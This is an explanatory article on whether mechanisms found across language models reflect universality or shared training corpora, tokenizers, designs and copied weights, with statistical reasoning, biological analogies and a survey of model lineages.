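# Shared training data and tokenizers as confounds in claims that language models learn the same mechanisms

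## What a universality claim says, and why shared causes weaken it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study which computations inside such a network produce its behaviour. They often find the same mechanisms in several models and conclude that language models in general learn them. This conclusion treats the models as separate cases, but their developers have often trained them on much the same text, split the text into the same units and started from the same published designs. Any of these shared causes could by itself lead the models to learn the same mechanisms.

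### Basic terms

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text, the corpus. The network reads this text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer, which the developer fixes before training starts, cuts the text into these tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or numbers. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, for instance, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these number tokens to study how models represent numbers.

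A network's architecture is the number and kinds of layers it has and how they connect. Most language models are transformers. Their characteristic components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The seed is a random number that sets a training run's initial weights and, usually, the order of the training text.

When a trained model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that responds to one recognisable property of the input. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a given behaviour, and a circuit is the set of connected components that carries out that computation.

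The best-known circuit in language models is the induction circuit, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). On a sequence of the form A B … A, it predicts B. The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it. The second, the induction head, uses that information to attend to the token that followed the earlier A, and makes that token more likely as the output. The rule holds whatever A and B are, so researchers can test for it on sequences of random tokens.

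A second standard case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Anna and Tom went to the market, Tom handed the basket to", a model should continue with "Anna", because the answer is the person mentioned only once. The task suits circuit work well because the right answer is unambiguous and a researcher can swap the names and watch which components change.

### The universality hypothesis

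In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The third claim is the universality hypothesis.

Their evidence came from image classifiers. In four networks of different design, they found units that respond to curves and units that respond where a finely textured region meets a smooth one. They also found a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365 instead of the more usual ImageNet, so the evidence included a change of training data from the start. They called all of it anecdotal and left open whether features recur across networks generally or only in low-level vision.

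How far universality holds affects how useful it is to study one model in detail. Olah and colleagues described spending thousands of hours on individual neurons. If universality held in the strongest sense, that work would apply to every later network, and researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate cases, in which only some lessons transfer. Automated tools that find circuits in each new model would make universality somewhat less important in practice, but researchers who cannot predict which models will share a circuit do not understand very well why circuits form.

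The hypothesis has weaker and stronger versions, which researchers do not always define the same way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "weak universality" for agreement in the algorithm and "strong universality" for agreement in the internal representations. They judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak form. They consider the strong form less well supported, partly because recent work has found the similarity measurements behind it fragile. An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), defines the strong version as the claim that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data distributions with similar techniques. Two models trained on the same corpus are a fair test of that claim but a poor test of the 2020 version,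 which has no such restriction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that researchers rarely say whether they mean matching features, circuits or algorithms.

### What makes a model, and when two circuits are the same

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance as m(A, θ, D), where A is the architecture, θ the set of starting weights and D the training dataset. This notation makes it easier to track what models have in common. Trott notes that the definition could include more terms. The tokenizer deserves its own term, T, because a developer can change it while keeping the text and nearly all of the architecture fixed. It could also be treated as part of A, since the network's first layer has one row of weights per token, or as part of D, since the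 network receives only token sequences.

Two models then count as separate cases only for the terms on which they differ. If they differ only in θ, their agreement shows that the starting weights did not matter, but not whether A, D or T did.

Trott describes the wider problem as one of sampling. Researchers who study a sample of four models usually want to draw conclusions about a population, such as all transformers, all models of English, or all language models. Psychologists have long drawn conclusions about people in general from English speakers in Western industrialised countries. The problem is worse in one way for interpretability researchers, because the existing models were built for commercial and research purposes, and hardly any were chosen to cover the range of possible models.

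There is also the matter of what "the same circuit" means. In Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language companion piece, the worked example is an imagined discovery in Pythia-14m, a very small open model with six layers of four heads. A researcher finds two heads that tie adjectives to their noun, both in layer 4, heads 1 and 2. If someone retrained the model from another seed, there would be no reason to expect the job to fall to heads 1 and 2 again, since the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Trott lists five things that might carry over instead:

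- Function. Removing the circuit changes behaviour in the same way in both models. Trott regards this as the minimal standard, and probably the only one strictly necessary.
- Development. The circuit forms at about the same point in training.
- Position. It sits in the same layer, or at the same relative depth in models with different numbers of layers.
- Relations. It has the same internal structure and connects to the same kinds of components, as an induction head depends on an earlier head that tracks the previous token.
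- Configuration. It occupies a corresponding region of the space of weights or activations.

Models can be alike in one of these senses and differ in another. In Trott's measurements of Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token form at consistent times but in less consistent places. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second kind of induction circuit in OpenAI's GPT-2. In this circuit, the first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes along its position. The second head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This circuit performs the same function as the first kind through different internal relations. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained could not have used it, because their design does not add positional information to the stream of activations that the heads read.

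Whether a universality claim holds can depend heavily on which sense is meant, as examples from two recent papers show. Fu and colleagues cite the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods as an example of unrelated lineages arriving at the same trait. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which found models of about a billion parameters producing the same capability through different circuits, cites vision in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods as an example of the same ability that relies on different protein families. Both are right about eyes, because the first describes the organ and the second describes the molecules. A universality claim that doesn't state its level of description can be compatible with almost any result.

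### Convergence, inheritance and the paths to a match

Agreement between models is convergence if it would arise even if they shared no specific corpus, tokenizer, design or weights, and inheritance if it arises because they share one of these. Inspecting the finished models alone seldom shows which it is, because both definitions depend on the result of retraining the models without the shared item.

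Shared training inputs can produce a match between two models in several ways. Training favours any internal structure that helps predict patterns in the text, so two networks trained on the same corpus are pushed towards the same structure, including structure that serves a quirk of that corpus. The order of the text may also matter, particularly for a match in when structures appear during training.

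The tokenizer affects the measured match between two models in two ways. It determines the problem a mechanism has to solve, since copying a name that is one token long is a different task from copying a name split into three tokens. It also determines the positions at which a researcher compares the models, which affects the measured match even if the tokenizer had no effect on what the models learned.

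A model's architecture limits which mechanisms are possible. Olsson and colleagues found that single-layer transformers do not form induction heads, as expected, because the circuit needs two heads in sequence. When they changed the design so that each position's key (the information an attention head matches against) mixed in the previous token's key, one layer was enough. Architecture can also produce similarity before any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity of models' representations with a standard index and reported 0.864 for randomly initialised networks and 0.612 for trained ones.

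Copied weights are the most direct shared cause. If two developers each train the same released model further, a feature found in both resulting models may have formed only once, in the original.

Models can also develop similar mechanisms through convergence. The world has regularities, people write about them, and any network that learns to predict a large body of text will learn some of them. The task adds further pressure, because keeping track of what has already occurred in a passage helps to predict the next token in practically any text. Whichever of these causes is responsible, the researcher sees a circuit in one model that resembles a circuit in another.

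The induction study covered 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, but they don't amount to 34 independent confirmations of a claim about text in general. The models varied in size, and some lacked the layers that sit between attention layers in an ordinary transformer. But each model was trained only once, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Most used one of two versions of roughly the same data mixture, drawn largely from filtered web pages and books. A further set of small models, trained only on internet books, provides the evidence on whether the results depend on the corpus. These limits don't weaken the study's main argument, which is about how induction heads relate to a model's use of context.

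### How much a second model adds

Two small calculations make the loss of evidence concrete. The numbers in both are invented for illustration.

Suppose a researcher has found a circuit in one model and is weighing two explanations. The general explanation is that practically any model trained on ordinary text forms this circuit. The corpus-specific explanation is that something peculiar to the model's training corpus produces it. The likelihood ratio of a new observation is its probability under the general explanation divided by its probability under the corpus-specific one. The researcher should multiply the odds in favor of the general explanation by this ratio.

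If the researcher examines a second model trained on the same corpus, the probability of a match is 0.9 under both the general and the corpus-specific explanation. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a match leaves the odds unchanged, as would matches in ten more such models. Now suppose the second model was trained on a new corpus, where the probability of a match is still 0.9 under the general explanation but only 0.2 under the corpus-specific one. A match then has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and someone who started at even odds should now put about 82% on the general explanation. A failure to match would be even stronger evidence, but against the general explanation, with a ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. With the old corpus, a failure to match would also have left the odds unchanged, because its probability is 0.1 under both explanations.

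Models that share a corpus are still worth comparing, because a circuit could usually also be an accident of one seed, rather than a result of universality or shared data. If a match has a probability of 0.1 under the accident explanation and 0.9 under either of the others, finding the circuit again with a second seed on the same corpus gives a likelihood ratio of 9 against an accident. This result doesn't show whether the circuit depends on the shared corpus.

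Something like the first calculation happens in practice. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* traced how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. Models in Alibaba's Qwen family had a highly consistent circuit, with a few attention heads writing the relevant signal. In other families the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. A researcher who examined only Qwen models would have found matches at several sizes, but all of them could have reflected a peculiarity of that family. The comparison does not identify which shared item is responsible, since models within a family tend to share several.

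(b) Effective number of cases. Suppose a study measures some quantity in n models, such as how strongly each shows the circuit, and averages the results. If each measurement has variance σ² and every pair of models has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average over m independent models would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative:

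m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight models correlated at 0.8 count as 8/6.6, or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, because the formula approaches 1/r, here 1.25, as n grows. Including unrelated models helps more. Eight models in two groups of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and zero between groups, count as about 2.4 independent models.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, all measurements have the same variance, the quantity of interest is an average, and r is known. Real models fit the first assumption poorly, since two sizes from one family have more in common than two models from different companies. Also, r measures how similar the models are relative to the variation in some population, so it is undefined until the researcher specifies the population. For example, eight models trained on one corpus with different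 seeds may be nearly independent samples of models trained on that corpus, but may amount to little more than one sample of language models in general.

### The same problem in species and cultures

Biologists and anthropologists met this difficulty long before language models existed. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that studies comparing traits across species, such as brain size and body size, treated each species as an independent sample. But closely related species resemble each other because they share a recent common ancestor. He imagined eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. A standard test treats them as eight independent points, but he wrote that there are very nearly four. In his worst case, 40 species fall into two groups of 20. The pooled data show a statistically significant relation between two traits that disappears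 within each group, and the 40 species provide closer to 3 independent points than to 40.

Sampling models at random does not make them independent. If two ancestral species each leave a hundred nearly identical descendants, a random draw of fifty from the two hundred is still effectively a sample of two. A random draw from a public collection of models has the same problem if most of them descend from a few parents.

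Ané (2008), in *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation*, calculated effective sample sizes on real evolutionary trees, including the uneven correlations that the simple formula leaves out. For estimating the common ancestor's trait, under a model in which traits drift randomly along the branches, 25 plant species counted as 5.54 independent ones and 49 mammals as 6.11. She also proved that if k branches leave the root of the tree, the shortest of them has length t, and the distance from root to tips is T, the effective number cannot exceed kT/t. With two branches at the root, the shorter running half the depth of the tree, the limit is 4, however many species are added. In both of her trees, 15 species chosen to keep the lineages that split off early were nearly as informative as the full set.

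Anthropologists call their version Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888 when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across societies. *Parasites and politics* reports that Galton described customs taken from a common source as duplicate copies of one original. It also notes that later writers described the problem as telling "historical" from "functional" associations, which is close to the distinction between inheritance and convergence. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example that countries with more Nobel prizes have more IKEA stores. Northern Europe has many of both, and each northern European country enters the correlation as if it were independent evidence. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* counted over 13,000 publications with "cross-national" in the title or abstract, and describes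 the standard practice as treating each nation as its own data point. As a partial remedy, George Murdock sorted roughly 1,200 peoples into about 200 clusters of closely related cultures, as the basis for a standard sample of 186 societies with relatively weak ties to one another.

The parallel with models is imperfect. A model can take its tokenizer, corpus and design from three different sources, so its ancestry is more like a network than a tree. Researchers can also retrain a model with one item changed, which nobody can do with a mammal. A deeper difference is that a model trained from random starting weights carries nothing over from older models in its weights, but shares an environment with other models trained on the same text. This is close to the one exception Felsenstein allowed to his warning. He wrote that species can serve as independent data points if their traits respond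 immediately to the present environment and retain nothing from the ancestor. Even then, he added, two traits may go together only because both respond to a common environmental factor.

### Is shared data a confound or the explanation?

The main objection to treating the corpus as a confound is that a corpus is the environment to which a model adapts. Sharks and dolphins have similar outlines because both live in seawater, and biologists call this the textbook case of convergence without treating the water as a confound. On this view, convergence in language models should mean agreement caused by data.

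Fu and colleagues found that language models of many designs, and older word-embedding methods that are not language models, represent numbers with periodic patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. The frequencies of number tokens in a training corpus have the same periodic pattern. Fu and colleagues call the similarity between systems convergent evolution and attribute it to shared constraints "from training data and tokenization".

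Whether shared training data confounds a universality claim depends on whether "the data" means one corpus, a language, or any text about the world. If the claim is that models trained on a certain corpus form a certain circuit, the corpus is a condition of the claim rather than a confound, and models trained on that corpus from several seeds are the right evidence.

If the claim concerns English, or text from the web, a single corpus provides only one case, and the researcher needs others. The periodic number patterns probably hold at this scope, since people who write numbers in base ten favour round ones in most kinds of text. Predicting the same patterns in text by people who count in another base would be risky. The part of the explanation that rests on the tokenizer needs separate treatment, because agreement that depends on a particular way of splitting numbers into tokens counts as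 inheritance under the definitions above, even though Fu and colleagues' phrase covers it.

The broadest universality claims cover models trained on any text about the world, and shared errors help test them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four families of language models on the properties of writing systems and found that they deviated from the record in the same directions. The study attributes this to training text from the same global web, which it takes to be the only thing the families have in common. It examined outputs rather than circuits, but the same reasoning applies to circuits. When models agree on something false about writing systems, the facts cannot explain the agreement. The agreement counts as convergence if the claim is about models trained on the web, but as inheritance from shared data if the claim is about models trained on any adequate description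 of the world.

Comparisons across languages come closer to testing the widest universality claims. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that the correspondence between brain activity and language models carried over from one language to another, and attributed this to the common world that all the languages describe. The transfer was weaker between more distant language families. The paper acknowledges that its sample leaned towards Indo-European languages and that speakers of similar languages may also write about similar things online. Shared topics in the corpora might therefore explain some of the transfer.

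Part of the dispute is over what "universal" means, and it disappears once a claim states its scope, but a factual disagreement remains. *Convergence Without Understanding* calls the similarity that survives training a "residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics" and denies that it points to a common model of reality. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) interprets the matches it finds as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that models' representations approach a common picture of the world. It cites agreement between vision models and language models, whose training data barely overlap. Yet it concedes that large current models cannot have completely independent training data, since Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on sources such as web crawls, GitHub, books and Wikipedia, and it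 describes separating shared data from shared world structure as an open question. The two papers disagree about how much of the regularity in web text reflects the world and how much is an accident of who wrote what, and training more models on the web cannot settle that question.

A universality claim therefore needs to specify which population of models it covers, what those models have in common, and in what sense their circuits are the same. "Language models learn this circuit" is too vague to test, whereas "Transformers trained on English web text form a circuit with this function" can be tested, and results from a single new corpus could contradict it. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) shows that specifying the scope of a claim can be brief. It compares nineteen models across seven tokenizer groups and finds that model family predicts agreement better than tokenizer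 does. It then cautions that family and tokenizer remain confounded, and that it makes no claims about the corpus because the corpus varied without control.

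## Which language models share corpora, tokenizers, designs and weights

*Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* compares nineteen models from eleven families, a wider range than most interpretability studies cover. But twelve of the nineteen were trained on the same corpus, the Pile, and eleven of those twelve use the vocabulary of either GPT-2 or GPT-NeoX. The overlap arose mostly because, for several years, few developers besides EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, offered both a model's weights and its training text. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internals, and the training text helps greatly.

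The table gives the ancestry of models that often appear in this literature. "Undisclosed" means the developer released the weights but neither the training text nor a description detailed enough to rebuild it.

| Model | Corpus | Tokenizer | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | WebText | GPT-2 | Transformer, learned position vectors |
| GPT-Neo | The Pile | GPT-2 | Close to GPT-3 |
| GPT-J | The Pile | GPT-2 | Transformer, rotary positions, parallel layers |
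| GPT-NeoX-20B | The Pile | GPT-NeoX | Close to GPT-J |
| Pythia | The Pile | GPT-NeoX | Close to GPT-NeoX-20B |
| RWKV-4 | The Pile | GPT-NeoX | Recurrent network |
| Mamba (original) | The Pile | GPT-NeoX | State-space model |
| OPT | Parts of the Pile, news, books, Reddit | GPT-2 | Close to GPT-3 |
| MPT-7B | Mixture of public web and code corpora | GPT-NeoX | Transformer, distance penalty in place of position vectors |
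| Falcon-7B | Mainly RefinedWeb | Falcon's own | Transformer, rotary positions, parallel layers |
| OLMo (first version) | Dolma | GPT-NeoX, modified | Llama-style |
| OLMoE | DCLM and parts of Dolma | Same as OLMo | Llama-style, mixture of experts |
| OLMo 2 | Mainly DCLM | From OpenAI's cl100k | Llama-style |
| Llama 2 | Undisclosed | Llama's own, 32,000 tokens | Llama |
| Llama 3 | Undisclosed | Largely from OpenAI's cl100k | Llama |
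| Qwen 2.5 | Undisclosed | From OpenAI's cl100k | Llama-style |

Six of these models were trained only on the Pile, and OPT was trained partly on it. Those seven models use only two tokenizers. The tokenizers in all sixteen rows belong to five lineages.

### The Pile

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825 GiB English corpus assembled from 22 datasets. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, are the largest part, at 18% of the training text. Other large parts are biomedical articles from PubMed Central (14%), the Books3 collection of books (12%), pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted (10%), arXiv papers (9%) and code from GitHub (just under 8%). The remainder includes court opinions, patents, film subtitles, chat logs, European Parliament proceedings and emails from the energy company Enron. Scientific, legal, patent and philosophical writing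 together make up about 37% of the total.

EleutherAI also repeated the parts of the Pile it considered better. One pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times and arXiv twice, and the repetition expands the dataset from 825 GiB to 1,254 GiB.

The Pile is an unusual training corpus, and every model trained on it has been exposed to the same quirks. *What's In My Big Data?*, a 2023 analysis of ten large corpora, found that nearly 1% of the Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long because they are computer-generated mathematics problems truncated at that length. It also counted 139 million documents in the Pile that belong to clusters of exact duplicates.

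Mamba's developers trained it on the Pile with the GPT-NeoX tokenizer so that they could compare its design with Pythia's, and interpretability researchers have since used the two models for the same purpose. Other popular open models, including OPT and the first LLaMA, often use parts of the Pile in their own mixes of training data, as Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) note in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. LLaMA's Books3 text, for example, came from the Pile. A study comparing Pythia with LLaMA therefore compares models trained on mostly, but not entirely, different text.

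### Web corpora drawn from one archive

Newer models rely much more on web pages, and most public web corpora start from Common Crawl, which publishes each of its crawls as a snapshot. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), Google's C4 came from a single 2019 snapshot, whereas FineWeb uses 96, nearly all that existed at the time. The web portion of the Dolma corpus (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) comes from 25 snapshots published from 2020 to 2023. FineWeb's snapshots include the one used for C4 and almost certainly all those used for Dolma.

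Corpora built from different snapshots can still share text, because the crawler revisits pages. When FineWeb's builders removed near-duplicates across all their snapshots, working from newest to oldest, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of the text that had passed filtering.

Some corpora also share rules for choosing pages. DeepMind wrote simple quality rules for the corpus behind its model Gopher, covering things like word counts and repeated lines. RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb all use them. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that DCLM adopted RefinedWeb's rules. Dolma and FineWeb also borrowed rules from C4. So two teams that never shared documents may still have discarded the same kinds of page.

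Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda-2*, merged four finished corpora and removed near-duplicates, which cut the number of tokens by about 11%. This figure understates how much text the corpora share, because one copy of each duplicated document remains. Merging two identical corpora would remove only 50%. The losses of the individual corpora are more informative. When a document appeared in several corpora, Tokpanov and colleagues kept it in the one they ranked highest. Dolma's web portion, which they ranked lowest, lost about 20% of its tokens. DCLM lost about 13%, nearly all because of overlap with an educational subset of FineWeb.

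These overlaps are smaller than the common origin would suggest, mainly because of heavy filtering. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, each use a small trained classifier to discard around 90% of the available text. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran both classifiers on one snapshot. Of the documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% passed both. Of the thousand websites that supplied the most documents to each selection, 368 were the same.

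The overlap is larger in languages with less text online. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) combined public web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and removed between 41% and 45% of the tokens as near-duplicates. A team can avoid most of this overlap by processing the pages differently, as the builders of ArabicWeb24 did. That corpus also comes from Common Crawl, but 94% of its documents remained after deduplication.

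Alrashed and Orabona treat each corpus that retains a document as an independent vote for the document's quality. They found that training on documents retained by several corpora works well, but the votes are less independent than this implies. One of the largest overlaps, over 9 billion tokens in Arabic, is between C4 and CulturaX, and CulturaX merges the multilingual version of C4 with another corpus, so part of the overlap is the same data counted twice. Counting Pythia and GPT-J as independent evidence for a circuit is the same mistake.

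Measured overlap also depends on what counts as the same document. *What's In My Big Data?* compared exact text and found that half of the distinct documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, come from C4, as expected, since RedPajama includes C4. But C4's documents made up only 0.04% of the English part of multilingual C4, which Google built from a larger selection of the same crawls and which has only ten times as many documents. Formatting probably explains this, because one changed line break prevents an exact match. A low figure from this method is therefore weak evidence that two corpora are independent.

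### Filtered web corpora are still different corpora

Web corpora differ measurably from one another. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small transformer to identify which corpus a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time when choosing among C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb (chance is 33.3%), and 60.7% of the time when choosing among five corpora (chance is 20%). On C4 and FineWeb alone, its accuracy was about 87%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task.

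The last result puts a rough limit on how much text C4 and FineWeb can share. Suppose a fraction p of the passages in each corpus also occurs, in identical form and equally often, in the other. No classifier can do better than chance on those passages, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 1 − p/2. An accuracy of 0.87 therefore means p is at most about 0.26. This limit applies only to identical text. A classifier can still tell apart two copies of the same web page if the corpora's builders extracted the text with different software.

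Much of the difference comes from such processing. When Mansour and Heckel stripped out line breaks, lists and similar formatting, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72%. A classifier given only word frequencies reached 63%, so the datasets also differ in vocabulary and subject matter, though these differences are smaller.

Differences between corpora affect what models learn. Mansour and Heckel trained models with 160 million parameters on each corpus and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On DCLM text, the model trained on DCLM had a perplexity of 32, while the models trained on other single corpora had perplexities between 45 and 57. Generated text also reflects the training corpus. A classifier trained on the original RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu text identified which of three released models had generated a passage 89% of the time, about the same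 as its accuracy on the corpora themselves.

The mechanism therefore determines whether two filtered web corpora count as one case or two. DCLM's text extractor very often puts blank lines between sentences, so DCLM and C4 are different environments for a feature that tracks line breaks. They are probably nearly the same environment for a circuit that handles subject–verb agreement, because both contain ordinary English from the same archive and no filter anyone has described selects for that kind of grammar.

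### Tokenizers

Developers reuse tokenizers even more freely than text. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. They observe that tokenizer design is often an afterthought and that many open models use an existing tokenizer. Meta used GPT-2's tokenizer for OPT, and EleutherAI used it for GPT-Neo and GPT-J. EleutherAI then made a new tokenizer for GPT-NeoX-20B and reused it for Pythia, and the developers of MPT, RWKV-4 and Mamba adopted it too.

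A tokenizer's vocabulary also reflects what was common in the text used to build it. Most of the tokenizers in the table use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. For GPT-2, OpenAI used a sample from WebText, its collection of pages linked from Reddit. For GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI used the Pile. MPT was trained on other corpora but uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, which splits text into units that were frequent in the Pile. Comparing Pythia with MPT therefore does not entirely remove the Pile's influence.

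GPT-J and Pythia were trained on the same corpus with different tokenizers, but the tokenizers differ only modestly. EleutherAI reported that the two vocabularies share nearly three quarters of their entries. The most important differences are in how they handle spaces. Pythia uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, which has extra tokens for the long runs of spaces that occur in code.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and they are a natural choice for anyone who wants an open alternative to Pythia. Their corpus is different from Pythia's, but the first OLMo and OLMoE share a tokenizer that is nearly the same as Pythia's. It is the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, which Pythia uses, with a few tokens added to stand in for personal information that the developers had masked. A mechanism found in both Pythia and OLMoE has therefore been found in models that split English text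 into tokens in almost exactly the same way.

The OLMo 2 developers switched to cl100k, a vocabulary OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and published in its tiktoken library. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, with 100,000 from tiktoken and 28,000 added for languages other than English. Alibaba's first Qwen report describes a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens that was built from cl100k, and later Qwen models have kept it with small changes. Llama 3, Qwen and OLMo 2 come from three different organisations, but their tokenizers are very similar for common English words.

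Llama 3 and Qwen share most of their tokenizer, but Qwen's developers chose to split numbers into single digits, whereas Llama 3 keeps those up to 999 whole. Agreement between the two models is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism in a study of addition than in a study of how models resolve pronouns. Comparing tokenizers only by name would miss this difference, so a careful comparison would check how each one splits the actual test inputs.

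### Designs

The open models that interpretability researchers used first form a single line of descent. GPT-2 is a stack of identical blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and it represents position by adding a learned vector to each token at the input. GPT-Neo has the same design, except that some of its attention layers are restricted to nearby tokens. GPT-J introduced two larger changes. It runs each block's attention and feed-forward layers in parallel instead of in sequence, and it uses rotary position encoding. This encoding rotates the vectors that attention heads compare, with the angle set by each token's position, so that the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia inherited both changes.

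Rotary encoding adds no position vectors to the activations that heads read, so the second kind of induction circuit, the one reported in GPT-2, would be difficult to build. If GPT-J, Pythia and Llama all lack that circuit, their shared use of rotary encoding is the simplest explanation, and the three results are not separate findings about language.

Most open transformers since 2023 take their design from Llama. It uses rotary position embeddings, normalises activations before each layer with a simplified formula, and has feed-forward layers in which one set of values gates another. Llama's developers took these parts from earlier work, and Mistral, Qwen and OLMo combine them in the same way with small variations. Controlled experiments tend to use this design too. FineWeb compared filtering choices by training over 70 models, all with the Llama design and GPT-2's tokenizer, and the fourteen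 TokSuite models use the design of Llama 3.2 1B.

The larger open models of 2025 and 2026 also reuse an existing design, though a newer one. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, combines compressed attention with many small feed-forward networks, called experts, of which only a few are active for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) follows that design closely but has more experts and fewer attention heads. Zhipu's GLM-5 (2026) uses DeepSeek's method for having each token attend to only selected earlier tokens.

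Sharing a design is a weaker link between models than sharing weights. Kimi K2's developers trained it from scratch, so any circuit it shares with DeepSeek-V3 had to form again. RWKV-4 and Mamba help test how much the design contributes, since they are the only models in the table that are not transformers. However, they have the same corpus and tokenizer as Pythia, so comparing them with Pythia does not vary the corpus, tokenizer and design all at once.

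### Copied weights

Continued pretraining means training a finished model further, usually on specialised text. Meta made Code Llama this way from Llama 2, and other researchers then made the mathematics model Llemma from Code Llama. A circuit found in all three most likely originated in Llama 2.

Other cases are harder to spot. Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 by removing parts of the 8B version of Llama 3.1 and then training what remained, using the larger models' output probabilities as a guide. They look like ordinary small members of a family, as Pythia-1B is, but Pythia-1B started from random weights. If a study finds the same circuit at every scale in both families, the small Llama models may have inherited it from the 8B model, whereas each Pythia model learned it in a separate training run.

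Early in 2025 DeepSeek released six models under its own name, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1. Much of these models' behaviour therefore comes from a different developer than their pretrained weights. The Llama-based and Qwen-based models started from different pretrained weights but were trained on samples from the same teacher, so any reasoning habits they share may well come from R1.

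### Copied outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, including any peculiarities. It transfers mechanisms less directly than copying weights does, because the student could in principle produce the same outputs by a different mechanism.

Mansour and Heckel measured the effect on outputs by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts. A strong classifier could tell the two unrelated models' answers apart 97.4% of the time before this modest amount of fine-tuning and 79.8% of the time afterwards.

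Mansour and Heckel also found that a small classifier could barely distinguish DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's on one popular set of prompts. Its error rate was 48.7%, although it separated the other pairs of models fairly well. A stronger classifier still made errors 30% of the time. The two models were considerably easier to tell apart on two other sets of prompts. They suggest that DeepSeek's training data may have included GPT-4o's answers to the first set. The results are consistent with this, but the evidence is circumstantial.

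Pretraining data now also includes text generated by language models. Nemotron-CC, which NVIDIA built from 99 Common Crawl snapshots, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Su and colleagues produced most of the synthetic text by having Mistral NeMo 12B rewrite web pages as encyclopedia-style passages, summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers, so any model trained on Nemotron-CC learns partly from Mistral NeMo's prose.

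Such rewriting may make different corpora more alike. In one of Mansour and Heckel's experiments, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased both C4 and FineWeb. The classifier could still tell them apart 83% of the time when GPT-4o-mini was told to keep the original structure, but only 66% of the time when it was told to avoid unnecessary formatting. Deleting the formatting mechanically resulted in 72% accuracy. The six-point difference is small, but it suggests that the paraphrasing removed something besides line breaks.

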